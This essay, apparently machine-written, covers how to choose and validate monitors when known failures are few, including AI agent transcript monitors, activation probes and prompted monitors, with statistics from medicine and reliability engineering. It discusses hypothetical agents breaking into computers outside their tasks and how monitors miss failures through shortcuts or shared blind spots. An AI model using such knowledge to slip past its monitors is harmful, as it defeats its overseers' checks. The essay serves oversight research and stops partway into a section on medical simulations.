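# Interpretability and the choice of monitoring model when labelled failures are scarce and costly

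## Monitors, labels and the two uses of interpretability

A monitor is a model or rule that scores cases and flags those that may be failures. Hospitals run monitors on patient records to find people developing sepsis, factories run them on sensor readings, and AI developers run them on transcripts, which are logs of what an AI system wrote and did. Most monitors learn from labels, which are judgements, usually by experts, of whether a case is a failure (a positive) or not (a negative). The failures that matter most tend to be rare and expert time is expensive, so monitor builders often have few labels for training and even fewer for testing. One proposed remedy is to use models simple enough for a person to read in full. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model computes.

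Suppose a developer of AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with software tools) has ten million transcripts of ordinary work and three confirmed cases in which an agent broke into a computer outside its task. The developer needs a monitor for the next ten million transcripts. It could write a short list of rules about commands and network addresses, train a neural network, or instruct a second language model to read every transcript. These numbers are realistic. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a scan of about 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) starts from one to three verified cases because such cases are scarce.

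### Measuring a monitor

Take one million transcripts of which 100 are dangerous, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A monitor flags 90 of the 100, so its recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is 90 per cent. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Reviewers now have 10,089 flags to read, and 90 of them are real. The share of flags that are real is the positive predictive value (PPV), here 0.9 per cent. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b:

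PPV = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

On a test set where half the examples are positive, the same monitor would have a PPV of 99 per cent. Such test sets are common, and both Tyagi and Heimersheim and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, use one. A low PPV wastes reading time, and repeated false warnings can also make people less willing to act on later ones, as *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out.

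AUC (also written AUROC) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and four negatives score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs and the AUC is 0.92. Some researchers prefer AUC-PR, the area under the curve of PPV against recall, when positives are rare. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that AUC-PR changes with the base rate and has no clear interpretation. They defend AUC as a measure of ranking but insist that no AUC value makes a model useful. They note that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, even though women who almost certainly need major surgery would then be advised against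 it.

A monitor with a good AUC can also have poor recall at the false positive rate a developer is willing to accept. McKenzie and colleagues built monitors to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. Their probes, a type of monitor described below, had a mean AUC above 0.91, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent the best probe caught 43 per cent of the positives and the best language-model monitor caught 55 per cent.

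Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, and that choice weighs false positives against missed positives. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of surgeons who perform extensive surgery when the probability of a malignant tumour reaches 10 per cent, and so accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. In general, choosing a threshold of t means accepting (1 − t)/t false positives per true positive. This arithmetic holds only if about one in ten cases with a score of 10 per cent is positive, and three positives are too few to check that.

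### Four shortages

"Too little data" can mean four different things, and they call for different remedies.

The developer above has few positives and many negatives. Reading more transcripts at random would barely help, because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 a reviewer must read 10,000 transcripts on average to find each new positive. Tyagi and Heimersheim worked under this constraint and set no examples aside for tuning their main monitors, reasoning that someone with only a handful of positives cannot spare any.

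A hospital with ten years of records that no specialist has reviewed has too few labels of either kind. An extra week of a specialist's time would produce both positives and negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim complain that earlier studies of scarcity mostly shrank both classes equally or made positives only mildly rare. Those setups are closer to the hospital's problem than to the developer's. But the developer may have the hospital's problem too without noticing, because nobody has read most of the ten million "ordinary" transcripts, and an unlabelled transcript can't be assumed to be a negative.

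Experts also disagree on some labels. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) gave 94 physicians, mostly intensive-care specialists, the same five written cases. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Agreement was no higher (0.28) among physicians who felt strongly confident in applying the sepsis definitions. For one patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34 per cent diagnosed septic shock and 30 per cent chose "none of the above". But 90 of the 94 diagnosed septic shock in a textbook case.

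Labels on transcripts of AI systems are no more reliable. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of paid annotators who looked for persuasion, deception and coercion in the same conversations gave matching yes-or-no answers 68 per cent of the time, a kappa of 0.27. Deception may be hard to label even for careful readers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. A model that states a falsehood may be playing a role assigned by its instructions or repeating a reflex from training, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. Collecting more labels of the same sort does not solve this problem. Researchers can drop the disputed cases, as McKenzie and colleagues did with conversations of middling stakes, but the resulting scores then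 apply only to clear cases.

Finally, labels can come late, or from cases unlike those the monitor will be used on. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026 and became known no earlier than August. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had plenty of labelled short prompts for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, but probes trained on them failed on long prompts. Training on long prompts raised the cost more than tenfold.

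### The candidate monitors

A points score adds points for each feature a case has and compares the total with a threshold (Hanselle, Heid and colleagues, 2024, *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning*). The 2HELPS2B score, which estimates the risk of seizures from a recording of brain waves, gives two points for brief rhythmic bursts that may be seizures, and one point each for a history of seizures, for isolated epileptic discharges, for any of three repeating patterns, for a repeating pattern faster than two per second, and for extra sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern. A total of 0 means a risk below 5 per cent, 1 means about 12 per cent, and 2 or more means above 25 per cent. A neurologist can calculate the score by hand and dispute any item in it, but this does not ensure that it works on data from a different distribution. Its designers meant it for continuous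 recordings, so Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, had to test separately whether it works on routine recordings of 20 to 30 minutes.

A logistic regression on named variables computes b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ, where each x is a variable such as age and each b is a learned weight, and turns the sum into a probability. A points score is the same kind of sum, with few terms and whole-number weights.

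A rule list is a series of if-then statements, of which the first that fits decides the case. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three; for everybody else it predicts none. On data from one Florida county its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. The algorithm behind the list minimises

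share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, each additional rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point. This procedure would return an empty list if run unchanged on the developer's transcripts, because catching all three positives in ten million would cut the error by far less than that. Someone would first have to decide how much more a missed break-in counts than a false flag.

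Flexible learned monitors lack this legibility. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. A person can read any one tree but not the combined vote. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with too many weights for anyone to trace.

The remaining candidates start from a language model that somebody has already trained on a vast body of text. As such a model reads, it turns every token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier on those numbers. The simplest, a linear probe, computes

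score = w · (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n

where aᵢ holds the activations for token i and w holds the learned weights. The model under watch produces the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero, and researchers can describe many of the entries, called features, in words. An SAE probe is a weighted sum over a selection of these features. For a fine-tuned monitor, engineers replace the language model's last layer with a classifier and retrain the whole model on labelled cases. For a prompted monitor they write an instruction and train nothing. According to *Hodoscope* (2026), human-written rules and prompted monitors dominate the monitoring of AI agents.

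| Monitor | Labels needed for training | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Points score | None if experts set the points; otherwise enough positives to choose and weigh each feature | All of it |
| Regression on named variables | More with every candidate variable | All of it, with effort if there are many variables |
| Rule list | None if experts write it; otherwise more with every candidate rule | All of it |
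| Random forest | Usually many | Single trees, not their joint vote |
| Neural network trained from scratch | Usually the most | Almost nothing directly |
| Activation probe | From a handful to some hundreds | The formula, not the meaning of its weights |
| SAE probe | Similar to an activation probe | Descriptions of features, if they are right |
| Fine-tuned monitor | Often more than a probe, depending on the model's size | Almost nothing directly |
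| Prompted monitor | None | The instruction, not how the model applies it |

The two scales do not line up. A points score that a committee of doctors wrote and a prompted monitor both need no labels to train, and they sit at opposite ends for readability. A shortage of labels is therefore no argument for readable models by itself. (All of these monitors still need labels for testing.)

Linear probes cause the most confusion because they have the same formula as a regression. A regression is readable because its variables have names, but a probe's weights apply to thousands of unnamed activations. Together they define a direction in activation space that nobody can interpret by reading the weights. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The weights of the probe on raw activations clustered near zero with no large outliers.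 The probe on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had a few large weights that identified particular features, but it was less accurate.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how much a probe's direction can differ from the concept its label names. They trained linear probes on an image network to detect 148 kinds of object, with 50 positives and 50 negatives for each. They then collected images that each probe had flagged wrongly, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe had flagged, and trained a second probe with these as its positives. The second probes detected the object with 74 per cent accuracy on average, although their training images did not contain it. The original probes averaged 81 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Much of the original probes' accuracy evidently came from features that tend to accompany the object. The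 same thing happens with text. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency".

### Structure that saves labels, inspection that supplies evidence

People who recommend interpretable monitors for rare failures may have either of two benefits in mind.

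One use of interpretability is to reduce the number of labelled cases needed for training. Rudin describes an interpretable model as usually "constrained in model form", and a constraint leaves fewer candidate models to test against the labels. With ten yes-or-no features of a transcript, for example, there are 45 rules of the form "flag if both A and B are present", and a few well-chosen cases can eliminate most of them. Without that constraint, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a verdict to every combination of the ten features, and twenty labelled cases leave at least 2¹⁰⁰⁴ of them. But if no pair of features identifies dangerous conduct, a two-feature rule will fail however many labels are available.

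Restricting which models can be fitted reduces the number of labels needed, even if the resulting model isn't interpretable. For example, engineers can penalise large weights in a probe, which amounts to assuming in advance that the weights are small. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that such assumptions can help when samples are few, but a penalised probe is no more interpretable than any other probe. A language model's earlier training also acts as a restriction. So if a points score beats a random forest when both are trained on thirty positive examples, that is evidence that restriction helps, but it doesn't show whether interpretability contributed.

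Interpretability also helps after training, when there are too few positives for a meaningful test. An engineer reading a rule list may see that one rule fires on the name of a server that happened to appear in all three known break-ins, and can delete that rule without any new labels. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine rather than disease. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, but reading the results exposed faults in the data, and fixing them improved performance significantly.

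This works only if people read the monitor itself. Rudin objects to the common practice of explaining a monitor with a second, simpler model that imitates it, because the second model can match the monitor's predictions while relying on different variables. Inspecting the inside of a neural network is also difficult. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imagines training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no example in the data can show which. Lee, Liu and colleagues accept interpretations as evidence only if the claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *Position* (2026), which argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a dangerous property is absent, also treats evidence from a model's internals as a hypothesis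 to test, not as a guarantee.

Inspection is also better at revealing a bad monitor than at confirming a good one. One absurd rule is enough reason to reject a rule list, but a list of sensible rules may still miss most future failures, and a reader can't work out its recall from the rules alone.

The two benefits lead to different predictions. If structure reduces the number of labels needed, restricted models should do best when positives are scarce and lose their lead as positives accumulate. If inspection provides evidence, people who can read a monitor should catch more of the faults that its test score did not reveal than people who see only the score.

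## Theory: what a handful of known failures can teach and prove

### Why assumptions help when cases are few

Suppose the developer with three confirmed break-ins wants to estimate how often an agent that breaks in also reads a password file. The agent did so in all three cases, so the obvious estimate is 3/3, or 100 per cent. A monitor that used this estimate would clear every transcript in which the agent reads no password file. A more cautious method adds two imaginary break-ins, one in which the agent reads a password file and one in which it doesn't, and estimates (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 per cent.

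The imaginary cases pull the estimate towards 50 per cent, a systematic error called bias. They also reduce its variance, which measures how much the estimate depends on which three break-ins happened to come to light. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. If the true share is 60 per cent, the plain estimate has no bias and a variance of 0.08. The cautious estimate averages 56 per cent, which adds a squared bias of 0.0016, but its variance is only 0.029, so its average squared error is less than half as large. With 300 known break-ins, the two methods do about equally well. If the true share is 98 per cent, the cautious method does worse with three cases because its assumption is badly wrong.

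A monitor has to learn many such quantities at once. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared two ways to learn them. Naive Bayes takes each feature separately and counts how often it occurs among positives and among negatives. It then combines the results as though the features were independent within each class. Logistic regression fits all its weights together and doesn't assume independence. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) points out that it still assumes a particular form of equation for the log odds.

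With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes and usually fewer. But Ng and Jordan showed that logistic regression can need a number of examples proportional to the number of features, k, to get close to its lowest error rate. Under some conditions, naive Bayes gets close to its own lowest error rate, which is usually higher, with a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of k.

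The logarithm comes from the counting. With m examples in a class, the chance that one estimated share is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). Naive Bayes estimates 2k shares, so the chance that any of them is that far out is at most 4k·exp(−2ε²m). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m = ln(4k/δ) / (2ε²)

examples of each class. For errors of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, that means 335 examples of each class for ten features and 565 for a thousand features.

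A hundredfold increase in features therefore requires less than twice as many examples. But 335 positives is still far more than three, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 somebody would have to label about 3.35 million random transcripts to collect that many. The proof also assumes that neither class is very rare and that a fair share of the features carry information about the class. If only a few do, small errors in a thousand irrelevant terms can add up and outweigh the terms that matter.

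Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 public datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test cases 1,000 times. Naive Bayes tended to lead when there were few training cases, and logistic regression tended to catch up or overtake it as the number grew, except in a few datasets, mostly small ones. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, ran further experiments and simulations and doubted that the pattern is reliable. It is best read as something that can happen, with no fixed sample size at which logistic regression overtakes naive Bayes.

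When the features are yes-or-no, both methods produce a monitor that sums one weight per named feature, so a person can read either equally well. Any reduction in the number of labels naive Bayes needs comes from its independence assumption, not from its legibility.

### Where prior information comes from

The two imaginary break-ins are a small amount of prior information, which is information built into a method before it is given any data. Monitor builders can supply more in several ways.

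Engineers can restrict the model's form. For example, an expert might choose ten named features, or require that more failed logins never lower the risk score. Limiting the features tends to make a monitor readable, but the rule about logins may not, since engineers can impose it on a neural network that nobody can follow. Rudin describes a spectrum from such lightly constrained models to fully transparent ones, in which a person can see how all the variables act together.

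Developers with few labelled failures can start from a pretrained model. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) applies Ng and Jordan's comparison to simple classifiers built on pretrained models. It gives a bound of order √(k/m) on the extra loss that logistic regression suffers from limited data, where k is the number of features and m is the number of examples. For a linear probe on 4,000 activations with 20 examples, k/m is 200, and a bound of that order guarantees nothing useful. If such a probe works anyway, this is probably because pretraining has already arranged the activations so that similar texts lie close together, and a few examples are enough to find the right direction. That arrangement is very valuable prior information, but it is not in a form that people can read.

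Developers can also manufacture examples of failure. A test team can have agents break into dummy servers a thousand times, and a simulator can produce the vibrations of a cracked turbine blade even if no such blade has cracked in service. Adding artificial examples is sometimes mathematically equivalent to restricting the model. For example, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that adding random noise to the inputs of a linear regression has the same effect as penalising large weights. Training on simulated failures brings its own assumption, that real failures resemble them. A monitor trained on break-ins to dummy servers may learn to recognise features of those servers rather than signs of a break-in.

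Both a random forest and a points score can use a thousand simulated break-ins. The advantage of a model with a readable structure is that an expert can examine its assumptions and object to them.

### What a perfect score proves

Testing is harder to rescue. Suppose surgeons have performed n operations without a certain complication. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Rates for which this chance is below 5 per cent are hard to believe, so the highest plausible rate solves

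(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the highest plausible rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for n above 30. After a hundred operations without a complication, the complication rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent.

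If a monitor catches all n of n known positives, its recall is above 0.05^(1/n) with 95 per cent confidence. A missed positive lowers this bound. The exact formula is needed because n is often too small for the usual approximation, 1 − 3/n, to be accurate.

| Positives tested, all caught | Recall is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

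A monitor that catches five out of five failures may still miss almost half of future ones. To show a recall of 95 per cent, it must catch 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if it misses one.

These figures hold only if the test positives are a random sample of future positives and nobody used them to build or choose the monitor. Both conditions are easy to break. Suppose a team tries 20 monitors, each with a true recall of 50 per cent, on the same five positives. If the monitors' misses are unrelated, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one monitor scores five out of five, and the team will naturally pick one with that score.

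Small tests also make it hard to compare monitors. On a test with five positives, a monitor with 90 per cent recall catches all five 59 per cent of the time, and one with 60 per cent recall does so 8 per cent of the time. A perfect score is therefore evidence that a monitor is the better one, but the better monitor still misses at least one positive 41 per cent of the time. This arithmetic doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so a five-item points score and a billion-parameter network need the same number of test positives.

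### Searching for the missed cases

With so few known positives, reviewers might hope to find the monitor's misses by sampling its output. The monitor in the earlier example flags 90 of the 100 dangerous transcripts in a million, along with 9,999 harmless ones, and misses the other ten dangerous ones.

Reviewers can measure part of this with little effort. If they read all 10,089 flagged transcripts, they will know exactly what share are real failures (the PPV). A random sample of a thousand transcripts will contain about ten false flags, which is enough for a rough estimate of the false positive rate.

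The reviewers cannot practically measure recall. The ten missed positives lie among 989,911 unflagged transcripts, so reviewers who checked a random 1,000 of these would find no positives 99 times out of 100. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 per cent of unflagged transcripts could still be positive, which is about 2,970 missed cases. The true recall is 90 per cent, but the reviewers could not rule out a recall as low as 3 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the ten, they would have to read about 256,000 transcripts.

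They could instead read the unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to find near misses, but it would skip any kind of failure that the monitor scores as harmless, which is the kind they most need to know about. They could also plant as many simulated break-ins as they like and count how many the monitor flags. That measures recall on simulated break-ins, but recall on real ones may differ.

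A second monitor of a different design could check the cases the first one cleared. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of positives, the two together will miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same cases, in which case the second adds nothing. Five known positives hardly help to decide between these possibilities, because the chance that together the monitors catch all five is 95 per cent with independent misses and 59 per cent with identical ones.

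### The experience of reliability engineers

Builders of aircraft and reactor computers ran into these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. A laboratory would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure if it ran one copy, and 114 years if it ran 10,000.

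Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years because each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before.

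They also look at redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. But in the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separately trained monitors could easily fail together too, particularly if they learned from the same few positives.

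Unlike flight computers, monitors of AI agents or patients don't have to meet a one-in-a-billion standard, and they can be tested much faster than they run in service. Butler and Finelli accept that very high reliability can in theory be measured for a slow system that testers can run fast. If the system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 1.3 years. A monitor can reread ten years of records in far less than ten years, so time is seldom the obstacle. Testing is limited instead by the shortage of real positives, which faster computers do not produce.

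Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the problem through Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a strength of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Someone with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours is then

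t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more and a one-in-ten chance of surviving 9,000 more. For an even chance of surviving a billion more, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. The only alternative is to start with a strong belief that the program is reliable. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only a thousand hours and wants an even chance of the program surviving a million has to more or less believe from the start that it will last that long.

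They give a similar formula for repeated trials. After n successes in n trials, an observer who began without an opinion should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a monitor that has caught five out of five, this is 86 per cent. That is a best guess for the next case, so it is compatible with the earlier 55 per cent, which is a cautious lower limit. But the best guess depends on what "without an opinion" means, and another standard way of expressing ignorance gives 92 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends that analysts state what they actually believe and why. Deliberately cautious figures can also backfire when someone uses them in a later decision.

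Littlewood and Strigini consider several kinds of evidence that could justify a strong belief in a program's reliability. A simple design leaves less room for undetected errors. A product also merits some trust if it differs only slightly from a trusted one or comes from a team with a good record. But nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and a few past successes support only a modest claim about the next product. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For a monitor of break-ins or deception, there is usually no formal definition of failure on which to base a proof. Combining all these kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but by their calculation not nearly enough to support the very low failure rates that aircraft need.

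The gap is narrower for monitors, since moving from a recall of "above 55 per cent" to a defensible 80 or 90 per cent is a smaller step than moving from a thousand hours to a billion. Modest extra evidence could therefore matter, and the candidates for it are the same, including simplicity.

### Many monitors that fit equally well

When there are few known failures, many monitors usually fit the labelled cases equally well. Ten features allow 45 rules of the form "flag if both A and B are present". Suppose all three known break-ins share four features: the agent worked at an unusual hour, contacted a new network address, read a password file and deleted logs. Suppose also that no labelled negative has more than one of these features. Six rules, one for each pair of the four features, then classify every labelled case correctly. If the agent in the next break-in reads a password file and deletes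 logs, but works at a normal hour and contacts no new address, only the rule that pairs those two actions will flag it.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose error on the data is within a margin θ of the lowest error achieved:

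error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of that type that belong to the set. In the example it is at least 6/45.

They also measure disagreement within the set as the average share of cases on which two different patterns of verdicts diverge. They calculate it on the same data that define the set, so it doesn't measure disagreement on new cases. The six rules return identical verdicts on every labelled transcript, so their measured disagreement is zero, even though five of them later miss the break-in.

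A larger Rashomon set is more likely to include a simple model, which helps people who want readable models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set guarantees that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists. Semenova and colleagues also give an account of why such sets are often large, starting with noise in the labels. If a model errs on 10 per cent of cases and chance flips a fifth of the labels, the model appears to err on 26 per cent, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Training results then predict results on new data less reliably. Analysts notice this in cross-validation, where they repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest, and they respond by choosing a simpler type of model. Among simpler types, a larger share of models is nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler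 model is more likely to be accurate enough.

The evidence for this chain is mostly experimental, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. When they added label noise to four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed more complex trees or more variables. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that in practice noise forces analysts to simplify, even when a complicated process produced the data.

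Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this argument to explain why simple models often match complex ones on tabular data about people. In one of her examples, from the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same test cases. But she limits the claim to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. She counts images and language as non-noisy and grants that neural networks dominate there.

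Monitoring tasks fall on both sides of that boundary. Chance partly determines whether a patient will have sepsis by tomorrow, and specialists disagree about the diagnosis even afterwards, so Rudin's argument gives good reason to expect a simple model to compete there. But a transcript, which is text, usually contains enough to settle whether an agent broke into a server, so the argument gives no reason to expect a rule list to compete on that task. Deception falls somewhere between, since the text is fixed but annotators disagree about whether it is deceptive.

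Rare failures cause a further difficulty, even when the labels are noisy. The usual definition of a Rashomon set counts all errors alike. With three positives in ten million transcripts, a monitor that never flags anything has an error of 0.00003 per cent, so for any ordinary margin θ the set includes it and a huge number of other useless monitors. A large Rashomon set is then no evidence about whether a simple monitor with good recall exists, unless missed positives get much more weight, in which case the result depends on three cases. Cross-validation can't support its step in the argument either, because holding out one positive at a time can only yield a recall of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. And a reviewer who wrongly marks 1 negative in 10,000 as a failure will add about 100 false positives to the training data for every million transcripts.

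So when there are few positives, monitors do tie, and the data do not favour the readable ones. But a readable monitor lets people break the tie with knowledge from outside the dataset. A security engineer who sees the six rules knows that intruders delete logs after reading a password file and that people in other time zones work at unusual hours, and can therefore pick the right rule.

### Readability or validation

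Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. She denies that such models must be less accurate, and she also gives practical reasons for using them. People can see what a transparent score leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting new arrests, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. Long lists of inputs also invite mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

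Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) would put testing first. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they recommend rigorous validation on data from inside and outside the institution that built a model, and caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Much of their criticism concerns explanations that developers add to an opaque model afterwards. Rudin rejects those explanations too, but she would replace the opaque model, whereas they would test it.

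*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes the reasoning behind the second position, which is that opacity is acceptable in a drug or a model once someone has shown that it works reliably and benefits patients. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. An intelligible theory can also do a lot of harm if it takes the place of a test. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they had a convincing explanation of why removing more tissue should prevent cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the explanation was wrong.

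This is a strong argument where tests are possible, but five known positives are too few for an adequate test. Trials can follow hundreds or thousands of patients who either recover or do not. The developer of a break-in monitor that catches all five known cases has a lower limit on recall of only 55 per cent. The case for tolerating opacity therefore doesn't justify an opaque monitor here. It doesn't justify a readable one either, because a rule list that catches all five has the same lower limit. The warning about mastectomy also still applies, because a list of rules that every expert finds plausible may be wrong.

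Part of the validation view still holds when labelled failures are scarce. Developers can still measure false positive rates, reject monitors that miss known failures, and test monitors on planted failures. They should do all of this even when a monitor is readable. But these checks cannot fully validate a monitor, so the decision has to rest partly on other evidence.

Inspecting a monitor can supply some of the evidence that a handful of known failures cannot, and it is most useful when those failures share a feature that the monitor could be using as a shortcut. Suppose a monitor is equally likely to be sound, with a recall of 90 per cent, or to depend on a shortcut that gives it a recall of 30 per cent. If the test set contains five break-ins that are a fair sample of future ones, a sound monitor has a 59 per cent chance of catching all five and a faulty one has a 0.2 per cent chance.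 A monitor that catches all five is therefore almost certainly sound, and inspecting it would add little. Now suppose that all five break-ins involved the same server and that the shortcut is the server's name. The faulty monitor is then certain to catch all five, so a perfect score lowers the probability that the monitor is sound from 50 to 37 per cent, and testing again on the same cases will not help. Someone who opens the monitor's rule list and finds the server's name there can tell within a minute that the monitor is faulty.

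Small collections of failures are often like this, because they tend to come from one incident, one hospital or one type of machine. Inspection is most useful for faults that the known positives share, because a test on those positives can't reveal them. Inspection works only if readers notice these faults, and whether they do is a question for experiments with human overseers. The two camps may be closer on this point than their slogans suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, reporting on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases.

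A clean inspection still does not quantify the monitor's recall. An organisation could in principle get a number by recording how monitors that passed inspection performed once more failures came in. If all ten of ten such monitors had proved sound, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give a probability of 11/12 that the next one is sound, provided it resembles the others. Few organisations have monitored the same rare failure long enough to have such a record.

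The remaining option is to rely less on the monitor. British guidance for nuclear power stations, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its developers believed it to be. Plants that needed more safety had to get it from separate protection systems. A developer whose monitor has caught five break-ins out of five could likewise decide what its agents may access on the assumption that the monitor will miss 45 per cent of future break-ins.

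## Medical simulations and comparisons on patient records

Medical statisticians can measure how many positives a monitor needs, which the developer with three break-ins can't do, because they have the records of thousands of patients whose outcomes are known. They train models on small samples of these records and test them on the rest. Their usual measure is events per variable, the number of positives in the training data divided by the number of candidate predictors. A hospital with 120 deaths and 12 candidate predictors has 10 events per variable, while the developer, with three break-ins and ten features, has 0.3.

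### The "data hungry" simulations

The claim that flexible models are "data hungry" comes largely from a simulation study by van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*. The study started from three groups of patients, each with between 7 and 12 predictors. The outcomes to predict were five-year survival in 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer (47 per cent survived), death within six months in 1,731 with traumatic brain injury (22 per cent died), and an abnormal brain scan in 3,181 with minor head injuries (8 per cent had one).

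They copied each group 6 to 20 times to make between 17,000 and 26,000 artificial patients per group. They then fitted five kinds of model to these patients: a logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between positives and negatives. Each fitted model was used in turn to generate the patients' true outcomes at random from its predicted risks. If the forest gave a patient a risk of 30 per cent, for example, that patient had a 30 per cent chance of being made positive. Every method was therefore tested on data generated by its own kind of model as well as by the other four.

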